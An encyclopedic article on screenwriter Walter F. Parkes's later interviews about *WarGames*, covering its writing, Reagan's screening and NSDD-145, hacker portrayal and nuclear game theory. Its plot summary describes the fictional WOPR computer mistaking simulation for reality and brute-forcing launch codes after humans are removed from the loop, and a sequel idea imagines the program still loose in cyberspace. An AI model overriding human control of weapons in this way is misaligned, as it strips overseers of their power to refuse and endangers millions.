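# Walter F. Parkes's later interviews on WarGames, artificial intelligence and nuclear risk

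## The film and its two writers

*WarGames* is an American thriller about a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war. John Badham directed it from a screenplay by Lawrence Lasker and Walter F. Parkes, and MGM/UA released it on 3 June 1983. The film cost about $12 million, took about $125 million worldwide and earned its writers an Academy Award nomination. Much of the action takes place at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian body that watches for air and missile attack. Since the film's twenty-fifth anniversary in 2008, Parkes has discussed it in interviews and on panels, often with Lasker. They have talked about hackers, government computer security and, from 2023, artificial intelligence (AI).

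Lasker recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he and Parkes had roomed together at Yale. Lasker, the son of the actress Jane Greer and a film producer, had been a journalist before he became a screenwriter. Parkes had studied anthropology and made documentaries, including *California Reich*, about American Nazis, which earned him an Oscar nomination. "We really approached it more as reporters," Parkes said of *WarGames* in MovieWeb's *The super-producer talks about the film he co-wrote 25 years ago*. The story originally had no computers in it; those came from months of research. The pair later wrote *Sneakers*, about specialists who break into computer systems to test their security, and produced *Awakenings*. Parkes went on to become a studio head and, with Laurie MacDonald, to produce films such as *Men in Black*,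 *Gladiator* and *Minority Report*. He also co-founded Dreamscape Learn, a virtual-reality teaching company.

### The plot as a chain of decisions

The story opens with two Air Force officers in an underground bunker receiving what looks like a genuine order to fire nuclear missiles. The missiles will launch only if both men turn their keys. The senior officer takes his hand away, and the junior one points a gun at him and shouts at him to turn the key. The order was a drill, and many other crews had also refused. *40 years ago wargames* (2023), an essay on a film blog, gives the failure rate as 22 percent, while Center for the Digital Future's *Retro futures* gives it as 20 percent.

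At NORAD, a computer specialist named John McKittrick says of those refusals that the crews failed because "they knew what it meant to turn the key", a line quoted in *Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel, 2021). He proposes to take people "out of the loop" in the missile silos. With a human in the loop, a machine cannot carry out a decision, such as a launch, unless a person approves it. General Beringer, the commander, wants to keep his men in the silos.

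Parkes told MovieWeb that Dabney Coleman, who played McKittrick, had complained that he did not know what he was doing in the scene where McKittrick wins approval to automate nuclear launch. Parkes gave him a long analysis, explaining that the officers believe in a human chain of control and feel threatened, while McKittrick treats the computers as an extension of his own personality. Coleman preferred a simpler idea, that McKittrick has three minutes to sell the idea before his audience stops listening.

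McKittrick replaces the crews with WOPR, short for War Operation Plan Response. In Mandel's description, networked computers feed data to simulation programs, which a control program with a learning algorithm and a fixed goal runs. WOPR simulates the Third World War around the clock, estimating Soviet responses to American responses, counting the dead and looking for ways to improve its score. Its creator, the AI researcher Stephen Falken, named the program Joshua after his dead son. Falken has since left the military, and the public believes he is dead.

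David Lightman, a Seattle teenager, then has his computer dial every telephone number in Sunnyvale, California, in search of a games company. One number leads to a machine that does not identify itself but offers a list of games. David guesses that "Joshua" will open a back door, a hidden way in left by a programmer. The program suggests chess, but David insists on "Global Thermonuclear War". He takes the Soviet side and picks American cities as targets, and the staff at NORAD see incoming missiles on their screens.

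They soon learn that the attack is not real, but the program keeps playing after David stops. It fills the screens with Soviet bombers and submarines, and NORAD raises its alert level. FBI agents arrest David, whom McKittrick takes for a Soviet accomplice. David escapes and, with his classmate Jennifer Mack, finds Falken on an island in Oregon. Falken is resigned to a war he thinks nobody can prevent, but the teenagers persuade him to go back.

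By the time they reach the war room, the screens show a full Soviet first strike. Falken tells Beringer that the blips are "phantoms" and urges him to wait for a real explosion before retaliating. Beringer waits, and when the bases that should have been destroyed report that they are unharmed, he prepares to call off the counterattack. But WOPR is still trying to win the game, and it starts to search for the launch codes by trying one combination after another. The staff cannot disconnect it, because the system will fire every missile if the computer shuts down, and the silos no longer have crews who could refuse to launch.

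### The two faults

Later discussion of the film focuses on two faults in this arrangement: WOPR cannot tell a simulation from reality, and the humans have given up their power to refuse to launch.

David asks the program whether this is a game or real, and it answers, "What's the difference?" It is designed to win by calculating moves and countermoves, and its design does not distinguish a move in the simulation from an order in the real world. This did no harm while WOPR only practised, but it became dangerous once McKittrick had connected the program's output to real missiles. Mandel notes that critics have usually taken the reply as a sign of the machine's limits; the historian Paul Edwards likened Joshua to a child playing a game. Mandel instead reads it as a forecast of later computer games, in which the line between the screen and the world matters less and less. That may be right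 about games, but the line matters as much as ever in nuclear command and control, and the older reading fits the plot better. Nuclear command and control comprises the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons.

People in the film have the same difficulty. The two officers in the bunker do not know whether they face a drill, a malfunction or a war, and the NORAD staff know only what their screens show. The officer who takes his hand off the key is no better informed than WOPR would be. But he is reluctant to kill millions of people on uncertain information, and nobody else can turn his key for him, so the missiles stay in place, and McKittrick counts such refusals as failures.

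His reasoning is defensible. Deterrence works by persuading an enemy that an attack will bring retaliation, and a force in which a fifth of the crews may not fire is less persuasive. An officer who refuses in a drill he believes is real would presumably refuse in a real war too. The plot favours the other side of the argument, because every attack in it is false and refusing to fire is therefore always right. Even so, it shows how automation can remove a person's chance to refuse. Beringer can hold back the counterattack because that decision still belongs to a person. Once WOPR goes after the launch codes, the only remaining barrier is a string of characters, which a fast enough machine can find by trial and error, a method that would not have won a reluctant officer's consent. Crick (2026) returns to the bunker scene for this reason in *Which games not to play*, an essay on AI, automation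 and the limits of delegation.

### Tic-tac-toe and nuclear war

Falken and David stop the launch by making the program play tic-tac-toe against itself. The method came from David Lewis, a young hacker who advised the writers. One writer recalled on StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War* that he called Lewis to ask how to get a computer to play itself, and that Lewis told him to set the number of players to zero.

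Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and a program can establish this by working backwards from the finished boards. A finished board is worth +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 if it is a draw. Any other position is worth the highest value among the positions X can move to if it is X's turn, or the lowest among those O can move to if it is O's turn. Repeating this back to the empty board gives 0, so neither side can force a win. A player can beat a careful opponent only by making two threats at once, which the opponent can always prevent.

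The result depends on perfect play. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games if every sequence of moves is counted separately, and only 46,080 of them, fewer than one in five, are draws. A program that moved carelessly would see a winner in most games. When a program plays itself, it can use whatever it learns about attacking as X to defend as O, so the wins give way to a long run of draws.

WOPR then runs quickly through its nuclear war scenarios, each of which ends with the message "WINNER: NONE". The computer calls nuclear war a strange game in which "the only winning move is not to play", gives up control of the missiles and offers Falken a game of chess.

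Tic-tac-toe teaches WOPR the concept of a game nobody can win, but not that nuclear war is one. WOPR learns that from its own simulations, so the conclusion is only as good as the model of war behind them. The film is a little vague about why years of the same simulations had not already shown it this. Falken says that futility was the one lesson he never managed to teach it.

The analogy holds on the point that matters most to the plot. If each side can answer any attack with a devastating one, no choice of targets or timing wins, just as no opening move wins at tic-tac-toe. Grasso (2016), in *Falken's Maze*, connects this idea with the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, which analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US military, helped develop using game theory. Not everyone accepted this idea. Herman Kahn, who had worked at RAND, argued in *On Thermonuclear War*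 (1960) that the West could survive a nuclear war, and estimated deaths, cancers and surviving industry for different cases. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that planned for fighting such a war successfully. Mandel links that debate to a character's complaint in the film that the war room believes in "acceptable losses". Kahn could have answered WOPR that wars without a winner can still differ enormously in how many people they kill, and that planners should care about the difference.

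The analogy fails because a draw in tic-tac-toe leaves both players where they started, while a draw in a nuclear war leaves both sides far worse off. Tic-tac-toe is zero-sum, which means that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and nuclear war is not. The figures below are only illustrative, and any large negative number would do for the war.

| Outcome | Side A | Side B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
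| Tic-tac-toe, perfect play | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear war, both sides strike | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| No nuclear war | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"WINNER: NONE" correctly describes all three rows. But a draw at tic-tac-toe is no worse for a player than not playing, while mutual destruction is far worse for a state than peace. WOPR's advice not to play is therefore sound because the losses are so large, not because there is no winner. Game theorists had long had more suitable examples, such as the prisoner's dilemma, which Grasso also traces to RAND. In that game, both players can end up worse off than they needed to be.

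Declining to play is not a move in tic-tac-toe, so a player who declines is no longer in the game. A state has to keep choosing not to attack, and its restraint does not bind its opponent. Under mutually assured destruction, each side holds back because it expects the other to retaliate, so both keep their missiles ready. Supporters of deterrence and of disarmament could both accept WOPR's line, and the ending doesn't favor either position. The writers have made only modest claims for it as a theory. One of them said on StarTalk that the moral "seems simplistic, but it sort of landed".

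### The interviews and panels

The two men's later remarks about the film come mainly from these occasions:

- **July 2008.** Both writers spoke to Scott Brown of *Wired* for an anniversary feature, which survives as text. Beale, in *Wired on The 25th Anniversary of WarGames*, lists them among its interviewees.
- **2008.** Google held a screening and a panel for the anniversary. Mandel cites a video of it, posted on 18 July, and quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the film's adviser Peter Schwartz. On StarTalk the writers recalled discussing the film at Google, without giving a firm date.
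- **Summer 2008.** Parkes spoke to MovieWeb by telephone, and the interview survives as text. For the anniversary DVD, released on 29 July, he and Lasker recorded a commentary with Badham, who mentions it in MovieWeb's *Director John Badham chimes in on the 25th Anniversary Edition*.
- **March 2016.** Parkes appeared without Lasker on *The Cybersecurity Podcast*, with the hosts Sara Sorcher and Peter W. Singer. The audio survives, along with a written account, The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*.
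- **March 2017.** Parkes joined a panel at the South by Southwest festival in Austin with the documentary director Brian Knappenberger and others. It survives in a programme entry, SXSW's *Narratives for the Digital Age*, and in a report for *The Verge* by Robertson, in *The co-writer of WarGames says he didn’t anticipate the dark side*.
- **About 2020.** Lasker, without Parkes, contributed to the oral history in MEL Magazine, which survives as text.
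- **2023.** Parkes and Lasker talked to the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and his co-host Chuck Nice on StarTalk. They had just received the Future of Life Award, a prize from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, for people whose help to the world went largely unrecognised at the time. The episode survives as audio, video and a transcript that does not name the speakers, so it is not always clear which of the two is talking.

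## 2008 to 2017: a film about hackers

By its twenty-fifth anniversary, *WarGames* had a reputation as a prescient film. According to Mandel, Sergey Brin called it "a key movie of a generation" at Google's screening in May 2008, and Craig Silverstein, the company's first employee, called it one of the few films that get technology right. On 24 July the film returned to American cinemas for one night to promote the anniversary DVD, as King's *‘83 ‘WarGames’ back for a replay* announced in the *Los Angeles Times*. The publicity, which a fan copied into the forum thread *WarGames 25th Anniversary Event*, promised interviews on how the film was "ahead of its time".

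When MovieWeb asked Parkes whether he had known while writing WarGames that it would stay so current, he answered, "No, none whatsoever." He said he and Lasker had concentrated on the work and had not asked what the story would mean in five or twenty-five years. In hindsight, the film's lasting relevance made sense to him, because computers were taking up more and more of the lives of very smart people, and the two writers had been able to see that. He was claiming only to have observed well, not to have predicted the future, and the history of the script mostly supports this.

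### From *The Genius* to *WarGames*

The script began as *The Genius*, about a dying scientist and a gifted boy. Lasker had seen a television documentary about the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose illness was taking away his speech. He told MEL Magazine that he imagined Hawking finding a unified field theory, a single account of nature's forces, and being unable to express it. Hawking would then need a successor who could understand him. Parkes had come across a book about a middle-class family, in Kansas as he remembered it, whose child was a super-genius. Combining the two ideas gave them two characters but no reason for the characters to meet.

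One of the WarGames writers recalled on StarTalk that he telephoned SRI, the Stanford Research Institute, the week after they got their deal. SRI's public information officer arranged about five meetings for them, the last with a group of futurists that included Peter Schwartz. Schwartz asked whether they knew what the video game company Atari was doing. He said the military was trying to build on Atari's work, and that this might be where the boy and the dying scientist in their story would come together.

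The writers still needed a way for a teenager to get into a military computer. Keith Critchlow, Parkes's partner on *California Reich*, told them that computers could connect over telephone lines, and Lasker said this made the story work. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, answered the objection that secret military machines had no outside connections. According to the writers, he told them that people who wanted to work from home at the weekend left themselves a way in. Lasker dated most of this research to 1979, four years before the film came out.

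David Scott Lewis, their young hacker adviser, remembers the turning point differently. He told VentureBeat in 2008 that he first had dinner with the writers at the start of 1979, after a friend at the William Morris talent agency put them in touch. In an undated interview with Fisher in *Q&A*, he said their story was then about a boy who wins a science fair and becomes Hawking's protégé, and that it changed direction when they met him. He took Lasker to a computer users' meeting and showed Parkes how to hack, which he thinks was the first real hacking either had seen.

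Lewis also says that David Lightman owes more to him than to anyone else "by far". Parkes told MovieWeb that the character was an amalgam of young enthusiasts the writers had met, including Lewis, and laughed off a rumour that Lightman was based on Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who later went to prison. The two accounts are compatible, since Lewis accepts that the writers had met other people. His larger claim, that meeting him turned the story towards hacking, is harder to accept in full, because the writers credit Schwartz, Critchlow and Ware with essential parts of it.

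Lewis's accounts also vary in their details. An early version of the script involved weapons in space, and Lewis told VentureBeat that a break-in at NORAD later replaced them. He told Fisher that space lasers and particle beams had been his own idea, which the writers scrapped. He told MEL Magazine that he met the writers around the time of Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield, but Reagan announced that plan in March 1983, when the film was nearly ready for release. The 1979 date fits Lasker's account much better.

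Badham told The Deadbolt (2008) that the writers were "kind of secret hackers themselves". But Parkes said "not at all" when asked whether he and Lasker had been into computers when they were younger, and Lewis's story of having to show Parkes how hacking worked supports that. Badham joined the film after the research, and by then the two writers probably did know a good deal.

### What Parkes thought in 2008

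Brown's oral history for *Wired* combined the writers' memories with those of real hackers, including Mitnick and John Draper. De Bord also lists William Lord, who commanded the US Air Force's new cyberspace unit, among its participants. In the oral history, Parkes rejected a fear common when the film was made, that computers would produce a generation of isolated loners. He thought he and Lasker had portrayed a gamer more than a hacker. He called the film naive about how much power hackers would have, but added that things had "all worked out".

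Parkes also told MovieWeb that the David of the first draft was edgier and more alienated than the boy Matthew Broderick played, and wondered whether the writers had been working towards "an untrue stereotype" of people who liked computers. By 2008 computers were so ordinary that Broderick's friendly David made the film feel more modern. Parkes thought Broderick's natural charm had helped the film enormously.

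Calling David a gamer is partly right, since it explains his motive. He is only after new games, and Schwartz said at Google that games bound together the young people "inventing a new world" with computers. That side of the character did not come from Lewis, who told VentureBeat that his own interest was in the military and that he had gone to meetings of an electronic warfare society. But "gamer" leaves out David's skill with computers, which he uses to break into his school's system to change a grade and then into NORAD's.

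"All worked out" was a generous verdict even then. No teenager had started a war, but when VentureBeat interviewed Lewis that summer at the hacker conference Defcon, he talked about organised crime stealing personal data, intelligence agencies breaking into foreign systems and the Chinese army's plans for information warfare. There had been a warning as early as the year of the film's release, when hackers called the 414s got into a computer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, according to Konow's (2008) anniversary article, *WarGames*.

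Parkes did not discuss artificial intelligence as a present danger in either 2008 interview. The closest he came was his story about Coleman and McKittrick's big pitch, which he told as a lesson about what actors need from a writer. Konow, however, listed artificial intelligence among the things the film had introduced to audiences, and wrote that the film had frightened people about AI-controlled weapons as well as hackers. Lewis told VentureBeat that he had long been sceptical of AI, though he expected to see more of it in computer defences.

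### Second thoughts in 2016 and 2017

By March 2016, Parkes was less comfortable with the film's portrayal of hackers. On *The Cybersecurity Podcast* he said he had asked himself whether he and Lasker had turned people who were often "very destructive into heroes". He also wondered whether the film had helped create a "hacker iconography" that was not necessarily a good thing. The Christian Science Monitor's account of the episode describes this as a long-standing worry, though his 2008 comments show little sign of it.

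Parkes was reassured by recently learning that the film had led to a government directive on computer security, and by seeing that *WarGames* and *Sneakers* seemed to have drawn people into the security profession. He was pleased that the films "didn't just create the forerunners of the Sony hack". In late 2014, intruders wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published employees' emails and unreleased films. The attack may have made the danger more vivid to Parkes because the victim was a Hollywood studio. But it is a poor example of what his films could have inspired, because the US government blamed it on North Korea, whose agents had little need to model themselves on David Lightman.

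He went further at the South by Southwest festival a year later. "But the thing we didn't think about was the dark side of David Lightman," he told the audience, as Robertson reported in *The Verge*. David and the characters in *Sneakers* were likeable heroes who defied the establishment, a type popular at the time. Parkes said the writers had never imagined that the world's systems would "become one big cybergrid", and so had not grasped how destructive hackers could be. He had at times felt "somewhat guilty" and wondered whether they had romanticised something. Again he took comfort in the people the film had inspired to work with computers.

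The explanation is a little odd. Comet TV, in a short piece on the panel, took Parkes to mean that the writers had underestimated how connected the world would become, and therefore how serious David's hacking could have been. But David's hacking nearly causes a nuclear war, and it would be hard to make the consequences worse. The film has no hacker who breaks into a computer to steal, blackmail or do damage. David's break-in at NORAD is a mistake that he tries to undo.

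Parkes described a remake on the same panel that would fill that gap. A young director he had met a couple of weeks earlier had suggested the idea and called it "WarGames: Breaking Bad", after the television series about a chemistry teacher who becomes a drug manufacturer. In this version, David would realise how much power he had and start to hand out his own justice and serve himself, while claiming to act for social equality.

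The idea partly returns to the David of the early drafts. Lewis told Fisher that the character in the original screenplay was darker, closer to Neo in *The Matrix* or Elliot, the troubled hacker in the series *Mr. Robot*, though still on the right side. In 2008 Parkes was glad that Broderick had softened the character, but by 2017 he was worried that the film had made hackers too easy to like.

Parkes's guilt and the comfort he took both rest on anecdotes, so it is hard to say how far either is justified. Lewis says a *60 Minutes* segment on computer crime, "Dial E for Embezzlement", attracted him to hacking. He wrote in for the transcript and went over it many times. A successful film with a charming hero could presumably have the same effect on many more people. But Lewis later became an executive at Microsoft, Oracle and Samsung, and the criminals and spies he described in 2008 had their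 own reasons for breaking into computers.

Another panelist, Brian Knappenberger, had made a documentary about the internet activist Aaron Swartz. He complained about a scene in the comedy *Bridesmaids* in which a police officer casually finds someone through their mobile phone. He said this was illegal and that the film made it look normal. Unlike Parkes, who was concerned about sympathy for people who break into systems, Knappenberger worried that audiences would stop noticing when the authorities misuse those systems.

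### Garages, bedrooms and large institutions

Parkes still thought the film had been right about one large thing. He told the 2017 audience that the world would change because of what people did "in their garages or bedrooms", not because of IBM, the government or Ma Bell, the old nickname for AT&T. The writers repeated the claim on StarTalk in 2023, saying they had come to see it while looking back at the film around the time of a lunchtime talk at Google. The claim doesn't contradict Parkes's earlier denial of foresight, since he noticed this only afterwards.

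The early history of personal computing supports him well. In 1975 *Popular Electronics* put a build-it-yourself computer on its cover, which excited readers including Lewis, then in his last year of high school. He had come to electronics through amateur radio, and he described the hacking of those years as a hobby people pursued alone. David's computer in the film, an IMSAI 8080, came from the same hobbyist market. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak started Apple in 1976 to sell a machine that Wozniak had designed in his spare time. Established computer companies had been slow to see why anyone would want a computer at home.

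The writers' example on StarTalk is weaker. They connected Apple's Macintosh, which appeared the year after the film, with a garage. By then Apple had been a public company for three years and employed thousands of people. IBM had released its own personal computer in 1981, and that design, which other manufacturers copied, became the standard in most offices. The internet grew out of a network that the US Defense Department funded. Mandel notes that in the 1960s people played the early computer game *Spacewar* in research institutions because nobody else had the machines.

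Even the hackers of the period depended on institutions. Lewis told Fisher that he went to monthly meetings at the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft, took the bus to RAND, where he could walk in without meeting any real security, and used the research library at the University of California, Los Angeles. The writers found their story in much the same places. The young hackers had time, curiosity and few rules, and they used technology that governments and large companies had often paid to develop.

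Brin and Larry Page worked on their search engine as doctoral students at Stanford, with some public research money, and moved the new company into a rented garage in 1998. When Brin praised *WarGames* at Google ten years later, the company had thousands of employees. By 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, was one of the largest companies in the world. The introduction to *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford (Brin, 2025), describes him as an Alphabet board member who has been involved in its Gemini AI models.

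Parkes's claim mostly fails for the strongest AI of 2026. The leading models come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A talented teenager in the 1970s could build a useful, perhaps competitive, home computer, but training a leading AI model takes data centres full of specialised chips, and money from the biggest technology companies and from investors who can put in billions. OpenAI and Anthropic did begin as small groups of researchers, which is closer to what Parkes had in mind, but OpenAI came to rely on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google, for much of their money and computing power.

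The version on StarTalk is easier to defend because it was about young people "using these extraordinary new digital tools" rather than building them. A student can now write software with an AI model that cost a fortune to train, or download a somewhat weaker one and change it at home. Students may well find uses that the large AI companies have not thought of, but they still depend on those companies, which decide what to release, what to charge and whom to refuse. The film is closer to this arrangement than Parkes's summary is. Falken wrote the Joshua program while working for the military, which owned the computer it ran on, and David reached it from his bedroom over Ma Bell's telephone lines.

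## 2023: the award, the film's influence and the turn to AI

On 13 November 2023 the Future of Life Institute announced that that year's award would go to five people behind two films about nuclear war. Parkes and Lasker received it for *WarGames*. The other three had made *The Day After*, an ABC television film of November 1983 in which nuclear missiles hit Kansas. Nicholas Meyer directed it, Edward Hume wrote it, and Brandon Stoddard was the ABC executive who insisted on airing it. The institute's press release, *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023), credits the films with raising awareness of nuclear war and leading governments to act against it.

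The award is for people who received little recognition at the time. The films' supposed effect on policy had gone largely unnoticed, although *WarGames* was a hit with an Oscar nomination and about a hundred million Americans watched *The Day After*. One of the *WarGames* writers joked on StarTalk that giving the award to two screenwriters was the institute's "one lapse in judgment". Earlier winners include the astronomer Carl Sagan and two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, whose caution in 1962 and 1983 may have prevented nuclear attacks.

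In his statement for the press release, Parkes said that *WarGames* began as a story about a gifted boy and a scientist who needs a successor. He said "our own journey as writers" led the writers to "the undeniable truth about the existential threat posed by nuclear weapons". This agrees with his 2008 account that the film grew out of research. But his earlier interviews were mostly about hackers, and the award statement does not mention hackers. The occasion probably explains much of this change in emphasis.

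### From Camp David to NSDD-145

The institute's most specific claim is that watching *WarGames* prompted President Reagan to look into the weaknesses of American defence computers and, 18 months later, to issue the first presidential directive on computer security. Most of this is well documented.

Lasker had known the Reagans since childhood, when they watched new films at his parents' Saturday parties. He told MEL Magazine that shortly before *WarGames* opened he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway, signalled that he would call her, and arranged a screening through her office. In the shorter version on StarTalk, he ran into her and she suggested the screening. In both versions, the film reached the president through a family friendship, and nobody in government had picked it out as a warning.

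The Reagans watched WarGames at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was in the room and remembers the film as sobering. Nobody spoke at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor replied that it could, because he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which David gets a payphone to work with the ring from a drinks can.

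On Wednesday 8 June Reagan met his national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss upcoming arms talks with the Soviet Union. Kaplan (2016) reconstructs the meeting in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot, while some lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

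In the StarTalk version, which is a little more flattering to the film, the generals beg the president to stop because they want to see it for themselves. Neither writer was at the meeting, so Kaplan's account is more reliable.

Vessey could answer quickly because some officials had worried about the problem for years. His staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a senior Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and that other countries could one day do the same to American ones. He was an old friend of Willis Ware, the RAND scientist who had told the writers about officers leaving a way into computers so they could work on weekends. Ware had been among the first to understand the danger that Latham confirmed to the president. In April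 1967 he had written a paper warning that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and take secret files.

Kaplan takes Reagan to have been asking whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers, though the question could have covered everything in the film, including a program that nearly starts a war on its own. Latham answered the narrower question. Kaplan does not describe any inquiry into whether computers should control missiles.

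A series of memos, working groups and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers. That was 15 months after the screening, so the institute's figure of 18 months is slightly wrong. The directive described the new machines as "highly susceptible to interception" and warned that foreign powers were already exploiting them and that terrorists and criminals could too.

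The directive, written mainly by Latham, put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to giving that power to an agency barred from spying on Americans, and Congress passed his bill overriding the directive. The directive's security committee issued policies later in the 1980s, although MEL Magazine says that privacy concerns prevented it from ever forming.

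The film also influenced Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering anti-hacking bills watched clips from *WarGames* and heard it described as realistic. Congress passed the first federal provisions against hacking in 1984, as part of a larger crime bill, and they led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American anti-hacking law. Parkes said on StarTalk that many of today's cybersecurity laws "sort of have their foundation in that screening". He was confusing those laws with NSDD-145, the presidential order that followed Reagan's screening. Congress would have known about such a popular film without Reagan. A House subcommittee also heard about a real case in September 1983, when one of the 414s, the young hackers who got into a Los Alamos computer, testified.

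Some policy on computer security would probably have come even without the film. President Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and computers were spreading through government offices. But Ware had been giving his warning for 16 years without much result, and President Reagan's question to his top general got an answer in a week. Kaplan's evidence supports crediting the film with starting the work that led to NSDD-145, though the directive's contents came from Latham and the NSA.

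Parkes knew none of this for more than thirty years. According to The Christian Science Monitor, he found out when Kaplan interviewed him for *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar published in March 2016. Parkes called the episode the "grand daddy" example of fiction affecting policy. Lasker at least knew about the screening, because he had arranged it. When the two men told the story on StarTalk, they referred to a book that had reported it in detail, presumably Kaplan's, so their retelling adds little independent evidence.

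### Reagan's nuclear policy

The institute gave the award for helping to prevent nuclear war, but the case that *WarGames* did so is much weaker. The press release says both films played "a profound role in reducing the threat of nuclear war". On StarTalk, apparently one of the writers said the film had also led Reagan to try to reduce that threat.

Weinberg rejects this, telling MEL Magazine that the idea of films influencing Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons is "just not true". He said Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his opinions on both subjects well before any of the Camp David screenings. As a former press aide, Weinberg has an obvious reason to present the president's convictions as Reagan's own. But he also wrote a book about the Reagans' film nights, which would be a more important subject if those evenings had changed history.

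Parkes does allow the film some effect, saying it weighed on Reagan's mind and "reinforced" his commitment to ridding the world of the nuclear threat. That is compatible with Parkes's denial, because the film could have strengthened a view Reagan already held. It is also much less than the institute claims.

The dates mostly support Weinberg. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which is roughly what the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty achieved in 1987. Talks on long-range weapons opened in 1982. In March 1983, more than two months before he saw *WarGames*, Reagan announced his missile shield and spoke of making nuclear weapons obsolete. The meeting where he brought up the film on 8 June was already about arms talks.

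*The Day After* is more likely to have affected Reagan, though the institute overstates its influence too. The institute says Reagan's memoirs show that the film changed his mind about nuclear policy and led him to sign the 1987 treaty. Meyer makes a similar case in the Los Angeles Times' *The three filmmakers who saved the world* (2023). He says Edmund Morris, Reagan's official biographer, told him that the only time he saw Reagan "flip out" was after Reagan watched the film. But Morris took on the role in 1985, two years after Reagan saw the film, so he was probably passing on something he had read or heard.

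Reagan's diary is more reliable. On 10 October 1983 he wrote that *The Day After* "left me greatly depressed", and concluded that the country had to keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. He was clearly shaken, but his conclusion was consistent with his existing policy. The case for *WarGames*'s influence includes no comparable entry. The Los Angeles Times article, which the institute lists among the coverage of the two films, mentions *WarGames* once, as a summer hit.

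David Scott Lewis, the writers' hacker adviser, told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, the Americans and the Russians both took more of their systems offline and put more humans in the loop. He called this the film's "true legacy". He offered no evidence, and NSDD-145 was about protecting information, not about who launches missiles. The film may still have reduced the danger a little through computer security, since keeping intruders out of military computers presumably makes an accidental war slightly less likely, but nobody has shown by how much.

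### What Parkes said about AI

The Reagan story strengthened Parkes's belief that popular films can explain difficult subjects to the people who make policy. He said on StarTalk that officials, like the public, find complex issues hard to grasp, and that stories can help. He added that stories can be "powerfully good, powerfully bad", and that many false ones were influential at the time. He and Lasker also briefly discussed AI in the conversation, which StarTalk released on 14 November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT appeared. The transcript does not name the speakers, so only some of the remarks on AI are certainly his.

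The remark that the AI in the film "knew better than we do" appears to come from the co-host, Chuck Nice, though it could easily be mistaken for one of the screenwriters'. It also gives WOPR too much credit, since the computer spends the end of the film searching for launch codes until two people teach it to stop.

Nice later suggested that without James Cameron's *The Terminator*, people would not think about AI the way they do. One of the writers, probably Parkes, replied that there had been a "spate" of films about digital technology running amok, and named *RoboCop*, *The Terminator* and, "in a funny way", *WarGames*. He thought it was somewhat useful to "demystify" the technology, so that people could deal with the opportunities of AI while staying very aware of its dangers.

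*WarGames* helped demystify computer break-ins. Audiences saw a modem, a telephone line and a password that a teenager could guess, and the Pentagon's own experts agreed that break-ins were possible. The film explains its AI much less well, and its two companions barely explain theirs. *The Terminator* made many people afraid of AI without explaining how it might work or fail.

Parkes was more critical when discussing what film someone should make today. This answer is certainly his, because it refers to "Larry and I". He doubted that anyone could start from a concept, since the result would be rigid, and *WarGames* had started from two characters. But on AI, he said, "we're pretty much depending on tropes of the last 20 years". He mentioned Cameron's films again, called AI "a much more complex issue than that", and wondered whether a story could get at it.

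He did not say which tropes he had in mind or what they leave out. Some are more than twenty years old. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American and a Soviet defence computer join forces and take control of the world. *WarGames* belongs to the same tradition.

If both remarks are his, Parkes thought that films about runaway machines help people understand AI, but also that people rely on them too much. These views can fit together, because a film can persuade people to take a danger seriously while giving them a poor idea of what it is. By 2016 Parkes suspected that *WarGames* had done this with hackers. The film led a president to pay attention to computer security, but its hacker was a charming boy who meant no harm, while the directive that followed dealt with spies, terrorists and criminals.

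### Joshua in cyberspace

Parkes said that he and Lasker had heard more than their share of proposals for a *WarGames* sequel, but he was drawn to the idea that the Joshua program had been "alive out there in cyberspace" since the first film. It would have kept learning and finding its way around for some forty years, while the distinction between the virtual and physical worlds shrank. "There is probably a good story to be told there," he said. Someone then proposed bringing Matthew Broderick back as the general.

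MGM had already released one sequel, *WarGames: The Dead Code*, on DVD in 2008. Parkes and Lasker did not write it. In that film, the old computer returns to help defeat a newer one. Parkes's idea also differs from the remake he described in 2017, in which David himself would become the danger. Six years later, he was interested in the program instead. His concern with the virtual and physical worlds may also come partly from his business, since Dreamscape Learn uses headsets to take students to an imaginary wildlife sanctuary in space.

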